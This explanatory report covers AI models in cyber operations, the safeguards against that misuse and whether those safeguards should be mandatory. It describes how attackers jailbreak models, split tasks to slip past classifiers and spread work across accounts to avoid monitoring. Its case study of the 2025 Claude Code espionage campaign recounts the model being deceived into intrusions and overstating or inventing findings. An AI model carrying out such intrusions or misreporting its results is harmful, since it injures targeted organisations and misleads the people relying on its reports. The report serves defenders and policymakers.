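# Offensive Use of AI Models in Cyber Operations and the Case for Mandatory Safeguards

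## How AI models are used in cyberattacks, and what a safeguard is

A cyberattack is an attempt to spy on, disrupt or damage computer systems without their owners' permission. Criminal groups attack for money, often by stealing data or locking a victim's files and demanding a ransom, while states attack to spy or sabotage. Much of the work is slow and takes skill, because attackers have to read unfamiliar code, write programs and try things that fail. Large AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have become good at this work because so much of it is ordinary programming. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026), the part of Google that tracks hackers, reported in May that attackers were moving from early experiments to "industrial-scale application" of such models.

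The companies that build AI models have responded with safeguards, which are measures to keep people from using a model for harm. They adopted most of these voluntarily. Whether the law should require safeguards depends a good deal on which part of an attack a model carries out and which safeguard could hinder it.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make the software do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone finds or uses before the software's maker knows about it, so no fix exists yet.

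### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists describe an intrusion as a chain of stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that AI can support attackers at several of these stages. The most detailed public figures on what attackers ask for come from one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorted the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The sample covers only people whom Anthropic caught and who left enough detail to classify. Together they used Claude for techniques in all 14 of the catalogue's broad categories, though very unevenly.

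An attacker begins by choosing a target and finding out who works there, which machines face the internet, and what software they run. A model can read through all this quickly and pick out software with published vulnerabilities. Attackers also prepare their tools at this stage, where the Anthropic figures are highest. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to help write malware, which is software built to do harm, and about 65% used it to hide files or code from security products. In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and studies for Congress, describes a June 2026 case in which an attacker set several AI agents to collect new techniques from security research, try them against different security products in a test environment, and report back.

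Next, the attacker has to get in by tricking a person, logging in with a stolen password, or exploiting a vulnerability. Models write convincing phishing messages, the fake emails that lure people into giving up passwords or opening infected files. Using a stolen password takes little skill. In February 2026, according to GAO, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords and no second login check. Exploiting vulnerabilities used to require the most expertise. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some they had not planted.

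The first machine an attacker reaches rarely holds what they came for, so they look for other accounts, gain higher privileges and move from machine to machine, a stage called lateral movement. Each step depends on what the last one turned up, so this stage traditionally required an experienced operator. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement. They averaged 56.4 on Guru and colleagues' 100-point risk scale, against 46.8 for the whole group. The scale ranks how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Over the year, the use of Claude to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Risk scores also rose, and the three researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that increase, but attackers do seem to be using AI in later stages of an intrusion.

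Finally, the attacker copies data out, encrypts it for ransom or destroys it. A model can read stolen files far faster than a person and pick out the valuable ones. Of the banned accounts, 56% used Claude to help gather data from compromised machines. Bengio and colleagues also cite a ransomware group that deployed a data-destroying script probably written by a language model.

### Uplift and autonomy

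*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes two ways a capable model can lead to a damaging attack. With uplift, a human runs the attack and the model makes that person faster or more skilled. With autonomy, the model is the main operator from the first survey of the target to the final theft.

Uplift is what a model adds beyond search engines and the hacking tools already in circulation. The cleanest way to measure it is a controlled trial in which two groups attempt the same task and only one has the model. Developers' own danger thresholds rely heavily on uplift, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most of those thresholds concern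 novices. They generally leave out skilled, well-funded groups, which may gain less from a model but could do the most damage with it. The companies also haven't agreed on how much uplift counts as "significant".

Novices seem to be gaining access to a wider range of techniques. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter report on the study of 832 accounts, the least skilled actors used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues write that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have suggested a mature and well-resourced operation. However, these averages count every technique the actors tried, whether or not it worked.

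Autonomous cyberattacks require an agent, which is an AI model that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal without a person specifying each step. The model runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Software called a scaffold gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. An attacker with enough computing power can run many copies of an agent day and night, whereas a human operator can attend to only a few targets at once and has to sleep.

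For a while, agents were too unreliable for this. They issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and got stuck on simple errors, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from end to end. But in November, Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Many known cases fall between the two routes, with a person choosing targets and stepping in for a few decisions. *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers research from July that found AI identifying flaws, generating commands and carrying out parts of intrusions.

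How an attacker uses a model affects how easy the attack is to detect. A novice who asks for ransomware reveals their intent in a sentence, while an agent halfway through an intrusion produces thousands of small technical actions, most of which a network administrator might also perform. Guru and colleagues concluded that the most dangerous attackers are now distinguished more by their scaffold than by the number or type of techniques they use. Anthropic has begun building detection aimed at long chains of automated steps.

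### Why defenders need the same abilities

Software makers search their own code for vulnerabilities to fix, and companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and explain how they did it. Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in a widely used database engine. An attacker would have searched in much the same way, but would then have exploited the flaw instead of reporting it.

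Cybersecurity is difficult to police because a defender and an attacker can type the same request word for word. This is known as the dual-use problem. Telling them apart requires knowing who is asking and whose system they are asking about. A model that refused every question about vulnerabilities would be of little use to a hospital's security team, while a determined attacker could switch to another model.

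It remains unclear which side gains more from AI. Defenders of private software have one advantage, which is that they can read the source code. Bengio and colleagues note that AI results on source code do not reliably carry over to systems whose code the attacker cannot see. But after finding a flaw, defenders must write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that was missed. Defenders in critical sectors also need reliable tools, whereas attackers can tolerate a tool that often fails, and there is no standard way yet to check the quality of AI tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends investing in AI that favours defenders and in faster ways of getting fixes installed.

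### The kinds of safeguard

The earliest safeguard is pre-release testing, in which the developer or an outside body measures what a new model can do and how well its protections hold. Testers may give it hacking puzzles or place it in a mock company network known as a cyber range. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing a model before any protections are in place, to find its full ability, then after they have been added, and again close to release. Results can overstate a model's ability, because it may have seen a puzzle's solution in its training data and a cyber range usually has no defenders. They can also understate it, since outsiders with better scaffolds have reportedly drawn more hacking ability from some models than the pre-release tests had found. Testing doesn't block anything by itself, so its value depends on what the developer does with a bad result.

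Refusal training is a safeguard built into the model itself. Developers train the model on examples of requests to decline, then use further training to reward good responses. Some now train models to give only the safe part of an answer when a request could be harmless or harmful. This training changes how a model behaves but doesn't remove the underlying ability, so people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Jailbreaks can be narrow, unlocking one behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole class of them. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

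Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check the requests sent to a model and the model's answers, and block those they flag as dangerous. Attackers try to get past them by splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts. A stricter classifier stops more attackers but also blocks more defenders.

Providers monitor accounts for suspicious patterns over time, such as a user asking steadily more specific questions about one exploit, and ban the account if the suspicion holds up. Suspending an attacker's account also makes it easy to disrupt malware that contacts an AI service while it runs, which researchers have found in experimental form. However, the model may already have helped the attacker by the time the provider acts. Human review is also slow, and legitimate researchers can look suspicious.

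Identity checks let a developer treat users differently. Anthropic now sends riskier dual-use work through a verification programme, so that only vetted defenders can continue. Restricted release similarly limits a whole model to selected or verified users, at least at first. Both depend on good vetting, but people can forge credentials or change jobs, and some insiders are dishonest. Small organisations may lack the staff to complete the process, which leaves some of the weakest defenders without the best tools.

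Developers usually combine several of these safeguards, expecting each to fail some of the time. But most of them work only if the model runs on computers the developer controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the trained numbers that make the model work, and run it on their own machines. Classifiers, monitoring, bans and identity checks then stop working, because the developer sees no requests and has no account to close. An attacker can leave out any classifier that came with the download. Publishing the weights also ends any restricted release. Refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, but a user with some skill can remove it with further training.

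Developers can still test an open-weight model before release, but they have to act on the results then, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo than most safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that it can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it may weaken useful abilities. That loss could be large in cybersecurity, where defenders study much of the same material. Attackers already use both open-weight and closed models, according to SecurityBrief Asia's account of Google's research, and a closed model whose weights were stolen would lose the protections that open-weight models lack.

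### Three meanings of "mandatory"

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models. These plans are mostly voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. A safeguard becomes mandatory when the law requires it and an authority can enforce it. People who agree that safeguards should be mandatory may still want different laws.

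The mildest kind of mandate requires a developer to disclose how it handles dangerous capabilities and to report serious incidents to the authorities, but largely lets it choose its own protections. California's SB 53 works broadly like this. Such laws give governments information that they mostly lack today, but do much less to constrain a company that openly publishes a weak plan.

A law can instead require technical protections. It might name a measure, such as running classifiers on every request about exploits, or set a result, such as withstanding skilled testers for a given time. Naming a measure is simpler, but the rule becomes outdated as attackers adapt. Setting a result requires a test that people trust, and the experts GAO consulted said that no widely accepted criteria exist for assessing the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI. The EU's AI Act partly takes this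 approach by setting safety requirements for general-purpose models, and an accompanying code of practice covers evaluation, risk mitigation and information security for the most advanced ones.

The strictest version requires an authority to approve a model before release. Some companies already set a similar condition for themselves. Meta's framework, for instance, rules out releasing a model that Meta itself rates as high risk. A licensing law would give that judgement to someone outside the company. With open-weight models, prior approval differs most from other safeguards because it applies while the developer can still withhold the weights. Incident reports arrive after copies have spread, and rules about classifiers or user accounts cannot be applied once people run the model themselves. The authority's mistakes also matter more under an approval rule, because defenders cannot use a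 wrongly blocked model either.

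## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, which writes and runs programs for users. The company traced the activity to a group that it named GTG-1002 and attributed, "with high confidence", to the Chinese state. The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and had got into a handful of them. The main source for this account is Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic believed the campaign was the first documented cyberattack to run at scale largely without human intervention.

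Misuse of Claude was quite different only months earlier. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that in March attackers were still copying and pasting from chatbot conversations. In a case Anthropic found in June, the attacker used Claude inside victims' networks but directed it throughout.

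### What Claude did and what people decided

Human operators first built a scaffold around Claude Code that divided an intrusion into small technical jobs, assigned them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. The scaffold also connected Claude to ordinary security tools, mostly open-source programs that professional testers also use. Klein told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part of the operation. Once the scaffold was built, an operator could enter a target and press a button.

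Claude then surveyed the systems of several target organisations at once and kept a separate record for each. At one organisation the group entered, Claude mapped the internal network and identified the databases and other valuable systems without step-by-step guidance. According to Klein, it reported its first findings to an operator and moved to the next stage only after that person had reviewed them.

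Next, Claude looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and tested whether they worked. In one example Anthropic described, Claude took one to four hours to get from the first scan to a foothold inside the network, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the break-in.

Inside a network, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, tried them on more machines and worked out which systems each one gave access to. Human operators reviewed the credentials and decided whether to use them on particularly sensitive systems.

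Claude had the most freedom when stealing data. At one technology company, it searched the databases, extracted records and sorted them by their likely value to an intelligence service. In Anthropic's example of such a job, Claude worked for two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. Claude also documented everything as it went, so the group could resume after a break or hand a campaign to someone else. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

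Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. Some credentials it reported obtaining did not work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. The operators had to check every result, which took up some of the time they had saved through automation. Most of the attempted intrusions failed, but Anthropic did not say how many failed because of Claude's errors and how many because of the targets' defences.

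Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress a fuller list of limitations that December. His testimony is in the hearing transcript, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He also counted the human approvals as a limitation, since the campaign could not advance without them. It is hard to tell whether Claude needed this supervision or the group simply wanted it. Even with a very capable model, a spy agency has reasons to have a person decide whether to break into a foreign ministry.

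### What the 80 to 90 percent counts

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's "tactical work", the hands-on steps such as scanning, testing exploits, trying passwords and sorting files. People did the other 10 to 20 percent, mainly starting campaigns and approving the riskier steps. The company based the estimate on the tempo of the activity, the number of requests and the patterns in them. It did not publish the calculation, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic counted commands, hours or something else. In the two examples above, the operator's share of the time works out at between 1 and 14 percent, which is compatible with the estimate.

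The figure appears to exclude the work of building the scaffold, because the human share that Anthropic describes consists of launching campaigns and authorising steps. It also gives little weight to the handful of approvals that determined whether a break-in happened at all. Nor does it measure success, since Claude could do 90 percent of the work in an intrusion that failed.

The figure also does not measure uplift. Ordinary hacking tools already automate scanning and password testing, so some of Claude's work would not have needed a person anyway. Klein and Graham's estimate that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people comes closer to measuring uplift, though Graham called it preliminary. Nobody compared the campaign with the work of a similar group that had the same tools but no model.

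People described the figure more loosely as it spread. In a shorter blog post with the same title as the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had performed 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign", with perhaps four to six critical human decisions in each hacking campaign. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* pointed out that this was not obviously the same claim as the full report's. Two US senators, Hassan and Ernst (2025), then wrote that Claude had executed "80 to 90 percent of the operation without any human involvement". This goes well beyond Anthropic's findings, since people approved several steps in that work.

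Anthropic's blog post originally put the attack's peak speed at "thousands of requests per second". On 14 November, a day after publication, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is at least hundreds of times slower. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person at a keyboard, but a simple script can match it, so speed alone does not show that a model was making decisions. Anthropic's argument from the volume of data is stronger. Claude took in far more material than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader.

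### Which safeguards failed and which worked

Refusal training failed first, because the operators deceived Claude about the purpose of the tasks and each task looked legitimate on its own. The company's monitoring then missed the campaign for a time. Graham told the committee that the group had spread its work across many accounts and hidden where its traffic came from.

One of Anthropic's automated systems flagged the activity and triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the first attack the company could confirm. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks and began building a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

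Two weeks was long enough for several intrusions to succeed. Banning an attacker's account does not remove them from a network they have already entered, especially if they have passed their access to another team, so being notified probably helped those victims more than the ban did.

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked why detection had taken so long. He suggested that a request for help finding one's own vulnerabilities should raise an immediate flag. That rule would have caught some of this activity, but because of the dual-use problem it would also have flagged many defenders.

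Anthropic could detect the campaign only because the group used a model running on Anthropic's own computers rather than an open-weight one. Graham called that an "enormous strategic advantage".

### The dispute over Anthropic's report

Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. Reports on hacking campaigns usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can search for on their own networks. Anthropic published none and did not name the tools the attackers used. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* compared Anthropic's report with two from the previous month on AI use by hackers with suspected links to China. The security firm Volexity had published indicators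 with its report, and OpenAI had matched the attackers' behaviour to MITRE's standard catalogue of techniques.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements. That answers part of the complaint, because some defenders did get the information, but it doesn't let anyone else check the story. Public indicators could have helped to confirm that intrusions took place, and perhaps who was behind them, but they would not have settled the most contested question, which is whether a person or a model chose each command. The best evidence for that is in Claude's usage logs, which Anthropic holds. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave the company credit for disclosing the attack but asked for prompts, code samples and failures. She wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated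 and how often people had stepped in.

MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* has since matched the reported behaviour to its catalogue, which makes the case easier for defenders to study. Nearly every entry rests on Anthropic's report, so it doesn't independently confirm the report's claims. Anthropic has continued to publish misuse reports, most recently in September 2026.

The attribution to China also rests on evidence that outsiders have mostly not seen. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state hackers, and said the targets fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence because anyone can imitate them. The overlaps would be much stronger, but Klein said he couldn't reveal everything behind the conclusion.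 MITRE used the phrase "likely China nexus". *The New York Times* reported that a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking.

Some experts found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected them to build something in-house, because a company like Anthropic was likely to notice them. She speculated that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Graham's simpler explanation was that they chose Claude because American models were the best available, which he credited to US restrictions on chip exports. His explanation is plausible, but it also suited Anthropic, which was urging Congress to keep those restrictions.

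Beaumont argued that the attackers had invented nothing new and that defenders could already detect their techniques. Graham agreed that none of the techniques were fundamentally new. Anthropic claimed that a model had combined familiar techniques across many targets with little direction. Some researchers doubted this. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that, in their experience, agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human input and were not much better than hacking tools that had existed for decades. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeats a remark from Ars Technica by Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group. He did not believe that attackers could "get these models to jump through hoops that nobody else can", and asked why models would give attackers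 what they wanted 90 percent of the time.

Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent describes Claude's share of the work, and Anthropic was open about how often that work was wrong. The method also had some precedent. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar scaffold that used one of OpenAI's models to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Doubts about whether agents could handle long tasks have become less plausible since then, and in November 2026 Google reported an attack that it called fully automated. This evidence makes Anthropic's account more believable in general, but it can't confirm what Claude did in September 2025.

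The angriest criticism concerned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulation would wipe out open-source models. He told Senator Chris Murphy, who had reacted to the news with alarm, that he was being played by people seeking regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own benefit. The Stack also noted that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, had praised a Claude model's ability to find complex vulnerabilities, but an outside researcher later showed that the model had apparently made up both a bug and its fix.

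Anthropic did have something to gain from the story, since it sells AI to defenders and its report ended by advising security teams to try AI. But it also had to admit that spies had got past its safeguards and used its product against real organisations, which made the report a poor advertisement. LeCun's employer had its own interest, having released some of the best-known open-weight models. Anthropic's requests to Congress after the attack did not include a ban on such models. Anthropic's interest does not make its account false, but it is a good reason to have someone else examine the logs.

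### How officials used the case

Congress took up the case within two weeks. On 26 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify. In its letter, the committee described the report fairly carefully, including the model's fabrications, and stressed that the misuse had happened "even when providers maintain strong safeguards". In the headline of its press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), it called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which is a better description than many that followed.

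On 2 December, Hassan and Ernst wrote to the National Cyber Director, the president's adviser on cybersecurity, to ask when Anthropic had told the government, whether the group had targeted US agencies or contractors, and whether the director knew of similar attacks. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, Lee argued that existing defences were not built for such attacks. Lee wrote of about 30 US targets, but Graham's written testimony had described the targets as foreign governments and global companies.

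Graham, testifying for Anthropic on 17 December, asked for more government testing of models, better channels for sharing threat information, and help for defenders. He wanted Congress to permanently establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, to which developers were submitting models voluntarily. He also supported light rules requiring the largest developers to disclose how they assess and reduce national security risks. None of these proposals would have required a particular safeguard on a model like Claude.

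Magaziner went further and asked whether the country shouldn't set baseline standards for the guardrails on commercial AI. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, answered by describing a security framework that Google publishes for others to use. Josh Brecheen, the Oklahoma Republican who co-led the hearing, doubted that safeguards would be enough, because he thought attackers would find other ways to get the technology even if American companies protected their models. Magaziner and Brecheen could both cite the Claude Code campaign, since Anthropic's safeguards had failed to prevent the intrusions, but Claude's involvement was known only because of Anthropic's monitoring.

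Much of the hearing was about China. Magaziner and Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, criticized President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips there. Graham warned that with enough computing power, Chinese developers could train models at least as good at hacking as American ones, and that attacks using them would be harder to detect. In written answers after the hearing, he called controls on advanced computing power "the single most important structural safeguard we have". In April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) mentioned the attack as background to an investigation into Chinese AI models, although the hackers had used an American one.

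## Google's report of a fully automated attack in November 2026

On 16 November 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly series on how attackers use AI, described a hacking system that could break into websites without human approval. In the 2025 campaign run through Claude Code, people had still approved the break-ins. Google's analysts found the new system, which they call exploit_agent, on an exposed server alongside data stolen from victims. They believe its operators were the first to automate the whole process from vulnerability research to intrusion.

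Exploit_agent monitored security fixes to popular web applications, identified the flaw each fix repaired, and attacked sites that had not yet installed the fix. The victim data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. It is unclear how much damage the attackers did. Matthews (2026) noted in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google had not disclosed how many organisations the attackers had successfully attacked.

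### What "fully automated" covers

Otto summarised Google's claim as an attack with no human involved at any stage. Kelli Vanderlee, one of the four Google analysts who wrote up the finding, made a narrower claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). She called it the first case Google had identified of attackers using language models to find a vulnerability, write the exploit and use it to get in. Her description doesn't cover what happened after the break-in. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords, installing backdoors and deleting those of rival hackers, and a person may have run these scripts. The stolen data suggests somebody got into real systems, but it doesn't show how much of the theft ran unattended.

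People also had to build the system and give it access to AI models. Its task was easier than "finding vulnerabilities" suggests, because somebody else had already found and fixed each flaw. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said that attackers were mostly still going after known problems that victims had not fixed, but much faster and at greater scale.

Even on the narrow reading, the attack was a change from earlier uses of AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* quotes Politico as saying that earlier AI tools often needed skilled hackers to guide them or fix their mistakes. An attacker who doesn't have to guide or correct the tools can attack far more sites at once.

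Google's evidence is also easier to interpret than Anthropic's was in 2025. Anthropic had to infer from usage logs what people outside its view were doing, whereas Google had the attackers' own software and some of what they had stolen. But Google also had a commercial interest in the findings, because the post announcing them, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promoted Google AI Threat Defense, a security product built on its Gemini models. The evidence came from one server, which is weak support for the claim in the post's title.

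Google also reported less automated cases. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes an intrusion in the US aerospace sector and a scan of many organisations in Asia. In both, the attackers used open-source AI frameworks for penetration testing. Google saw attackers using such frameworks for individual steps of an intrusion. It also reported that a group with links to China was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

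### Who ran it

The suggestion that the attackers spoke Russian rests on Russian comments in the system's code. One was an instruction to enter the access keys for AI services "right here, not in the chat". Google did not name a group or a government, and Information Age reported only that a Russian speaker may have developed the system, operated it, or both.

Comments like these are weak evidence, because hackers reuse each other's code and anyone can add a few lines of Russian to mislead investigators. Even if the attackers did speak Russian, that would be little evidence of who they worked for, since many people outside Russia speak it. The choice of French media and education sites doesn't settle the question either, because a criminal looking for easy targets or a state interested in French public opinion could have chosen them. The uncertainty matters more for deciding how to respond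 than for judging the technology, since sanctions and arrests require knowing who was responsible.

### From an AI-written exploit to an unattended attack

Google had been watching for a fully automated attack all year. In April, its head of threat intelligence, Sandra Joyce, said that nobody had yet widely observed AI agents carrying out attacks on a mass scale by themselves, according to *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

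In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed attackers had developed with AI. A group of criminals had planned to use it on a large scale against a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The flaw let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a fix, and Google said it may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, reported that the criminals' own errors had probably interfered with the exploit.

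Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its reasons included textbook-style formatting, lengthy explanatory comments and a severity score that the model had apparently invented. These are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that one found the flaw. Google also argued that the flaw came from a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a kind of error that language models are good at spotting and older scanning tools tend to miss. That is plausible, but a person could have spotted it too. Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini.

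In September, Google described a theft of thousands of login credentials. The attackers, who were probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then put together a set of AI agents that scanned for targets and collected credentials. The whole campaign took less than six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the agents fixed their own technical problems and sent their traffic from the victim's addresses so that it looked legitimate.

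People had still set up that campaign, and Google said at the time that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. A suspected Chinese espionage group had tried to build one with Gemini, but Google disabled its accounts and other assets before the group finished. Exploit_agent appeared in the next report, about two months later. Google found it through an exposed server, so similar systems may have been running earlier on better-secured servers.

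### Patching against exploitation

When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, and the difference often reveals the flaw. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is then at greater risk. Finding the flaw this way used to take enough skill and effort that defenders had some time to test and install the patch. If a model does the work automatically whenever a patch appears, defenders lose much of that time, while testing and installing still take as long as before.

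Google suspects that attackers find working from a published patch more efficient than hunting for zero-days, because the patch limits how much code they have to examine. Security specialists call a flaw with a public fix an n-day, where n is the number of days since the flaw became known.

Two flaws in print management software from the Australian company PaperCut show how quickly vulnerabilities can be exploited. Attackers were already exploiting them in late August, before the company knew about them. Once the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits in less than a day. Four days after disclosure, a new campaign hit hundreds of organisations. Investigators believe the attackers also used language models to write their exploits. In one network, the attackers gained full administrator control within minutes.

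Defenders can also start this race when they use AI to find flaws. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an AI research agent found on its own. Within four days of its disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and five more groups had joined by the end of the week. It would have been worse if attackers had found the flaw first, but each discovery by a defender leads to another patch that customers have to install quickly, and there are now many more patches. Newly disclosed vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August.

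Attackers have become faster partly for reasons other than AI. In *Look What You Made Us Patch* (2026), Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues reviewed the zero-days of 2025 for Google and found that the gap between disclosure and widespread exploitation was already shrinking. They pointed to Chinese espionage groups that had become better at developing exploits and sharing them with each other. Some of the speed in 2026 probably has the same causes, since sharing a working exploit lets other groups attack sooner even without AI.

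### Noisy tools and broken exploits

For now, systems like exploit_agent are easier to detect than a careful human intruder. Google found that AI tools running without restrictions leave a lot of traces, because their operators choose speed over stealth. That choice may suit a criminal who needs only an hour in a network, but not a spy who wants to stay for years. After the September report, Hultquist predicted that criminals would move towards attacks "that are faster than we can respond to". Detecting such attacks helps only if a person or an automated defence acts in time.

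Much of what attackers produce with AI also doesn't work. On 21 October, developers patched two vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most of them did nothing, and Google thought they were probably AI-generated. Claude had made similar errors in the 2025 espionage campaign, where people had to check its findings. An automated system can test an exploit by running it against a target, so failed exploits do attackers little harm beyond wasted computing time and some extra noise. Defenders have to find the few working exploits among the hundreds.

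### What the zero-day counts can show

Google also published figures that seem to show a sharp rise in zero-day attacks. It counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with a monthly rate of 11 earlier in the year and an average of eight in 2025. The 2025 average is consistent with the review by Charrier and colleagues, which counted 90 that year and between 60 and 100 a year since 2021. Even if August was unusual, the earlier 2026 rate would produce 132 in a full year, well above that range.

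The timing fits the spread of capable models, but the counts don't show who found each flaw or how. Charrier and colleagues attributed more of the 2025 zero-days to companies that sell spyware than to traditional state espionage groups, so a busy year for spyware sellers could also raise the total. Attackers sometimes need several flaws for one break-in, and each counts separately.

Google's zero-day count also includes any flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public, even if the maker already knew about it. With twice as many vulnerabilities coming to light each month, makers may have more known but unpatched flaws, and the count rises when attackers exploit one before its patch is released. Better detection can also raise the figures, since they cover only cases that somebody has noticed and disclosed. The figures also change later, because evidence of exploitation often surfaces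 long after a flaw becomes public, as The Next Web pointed out in July. This makes any recent month hard to compare with an older one.

Google's explanations don't fit together perfectly. In September it counted 141 vulnerabilities that had been both disclosed and exploited between January and August, already more than the 127 in all of 2025. It attributed the rise to attackers quickly using dangerous exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". But if attackers used 11 zero-days a month from January to July and 22 in August, the total was 99, or about 70% of the 141, which is about the same share as in 2025. On these numbers, zero-days rose about as fast as exploited vulnerabilities overall, though Google may have revised its figures between the two reports or counted different things in each.

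None of the zero-day figures cover attacks like exploit_agent's, which targeted flaws that already had patches. Better measures of that threat would be the time between a patch's release and the first attack, and the share of attacks in which investigators found signs of AI use.

### Several models in one attack

Exploit_agent used several commercial frontier models, as well as models running on machines the attackers controlled. This limits what any one AI company could have done about it. Each company sees only the requests that reach its own model, and many of those would have looked ordinary, because defenders also compare patched and unpatched code.

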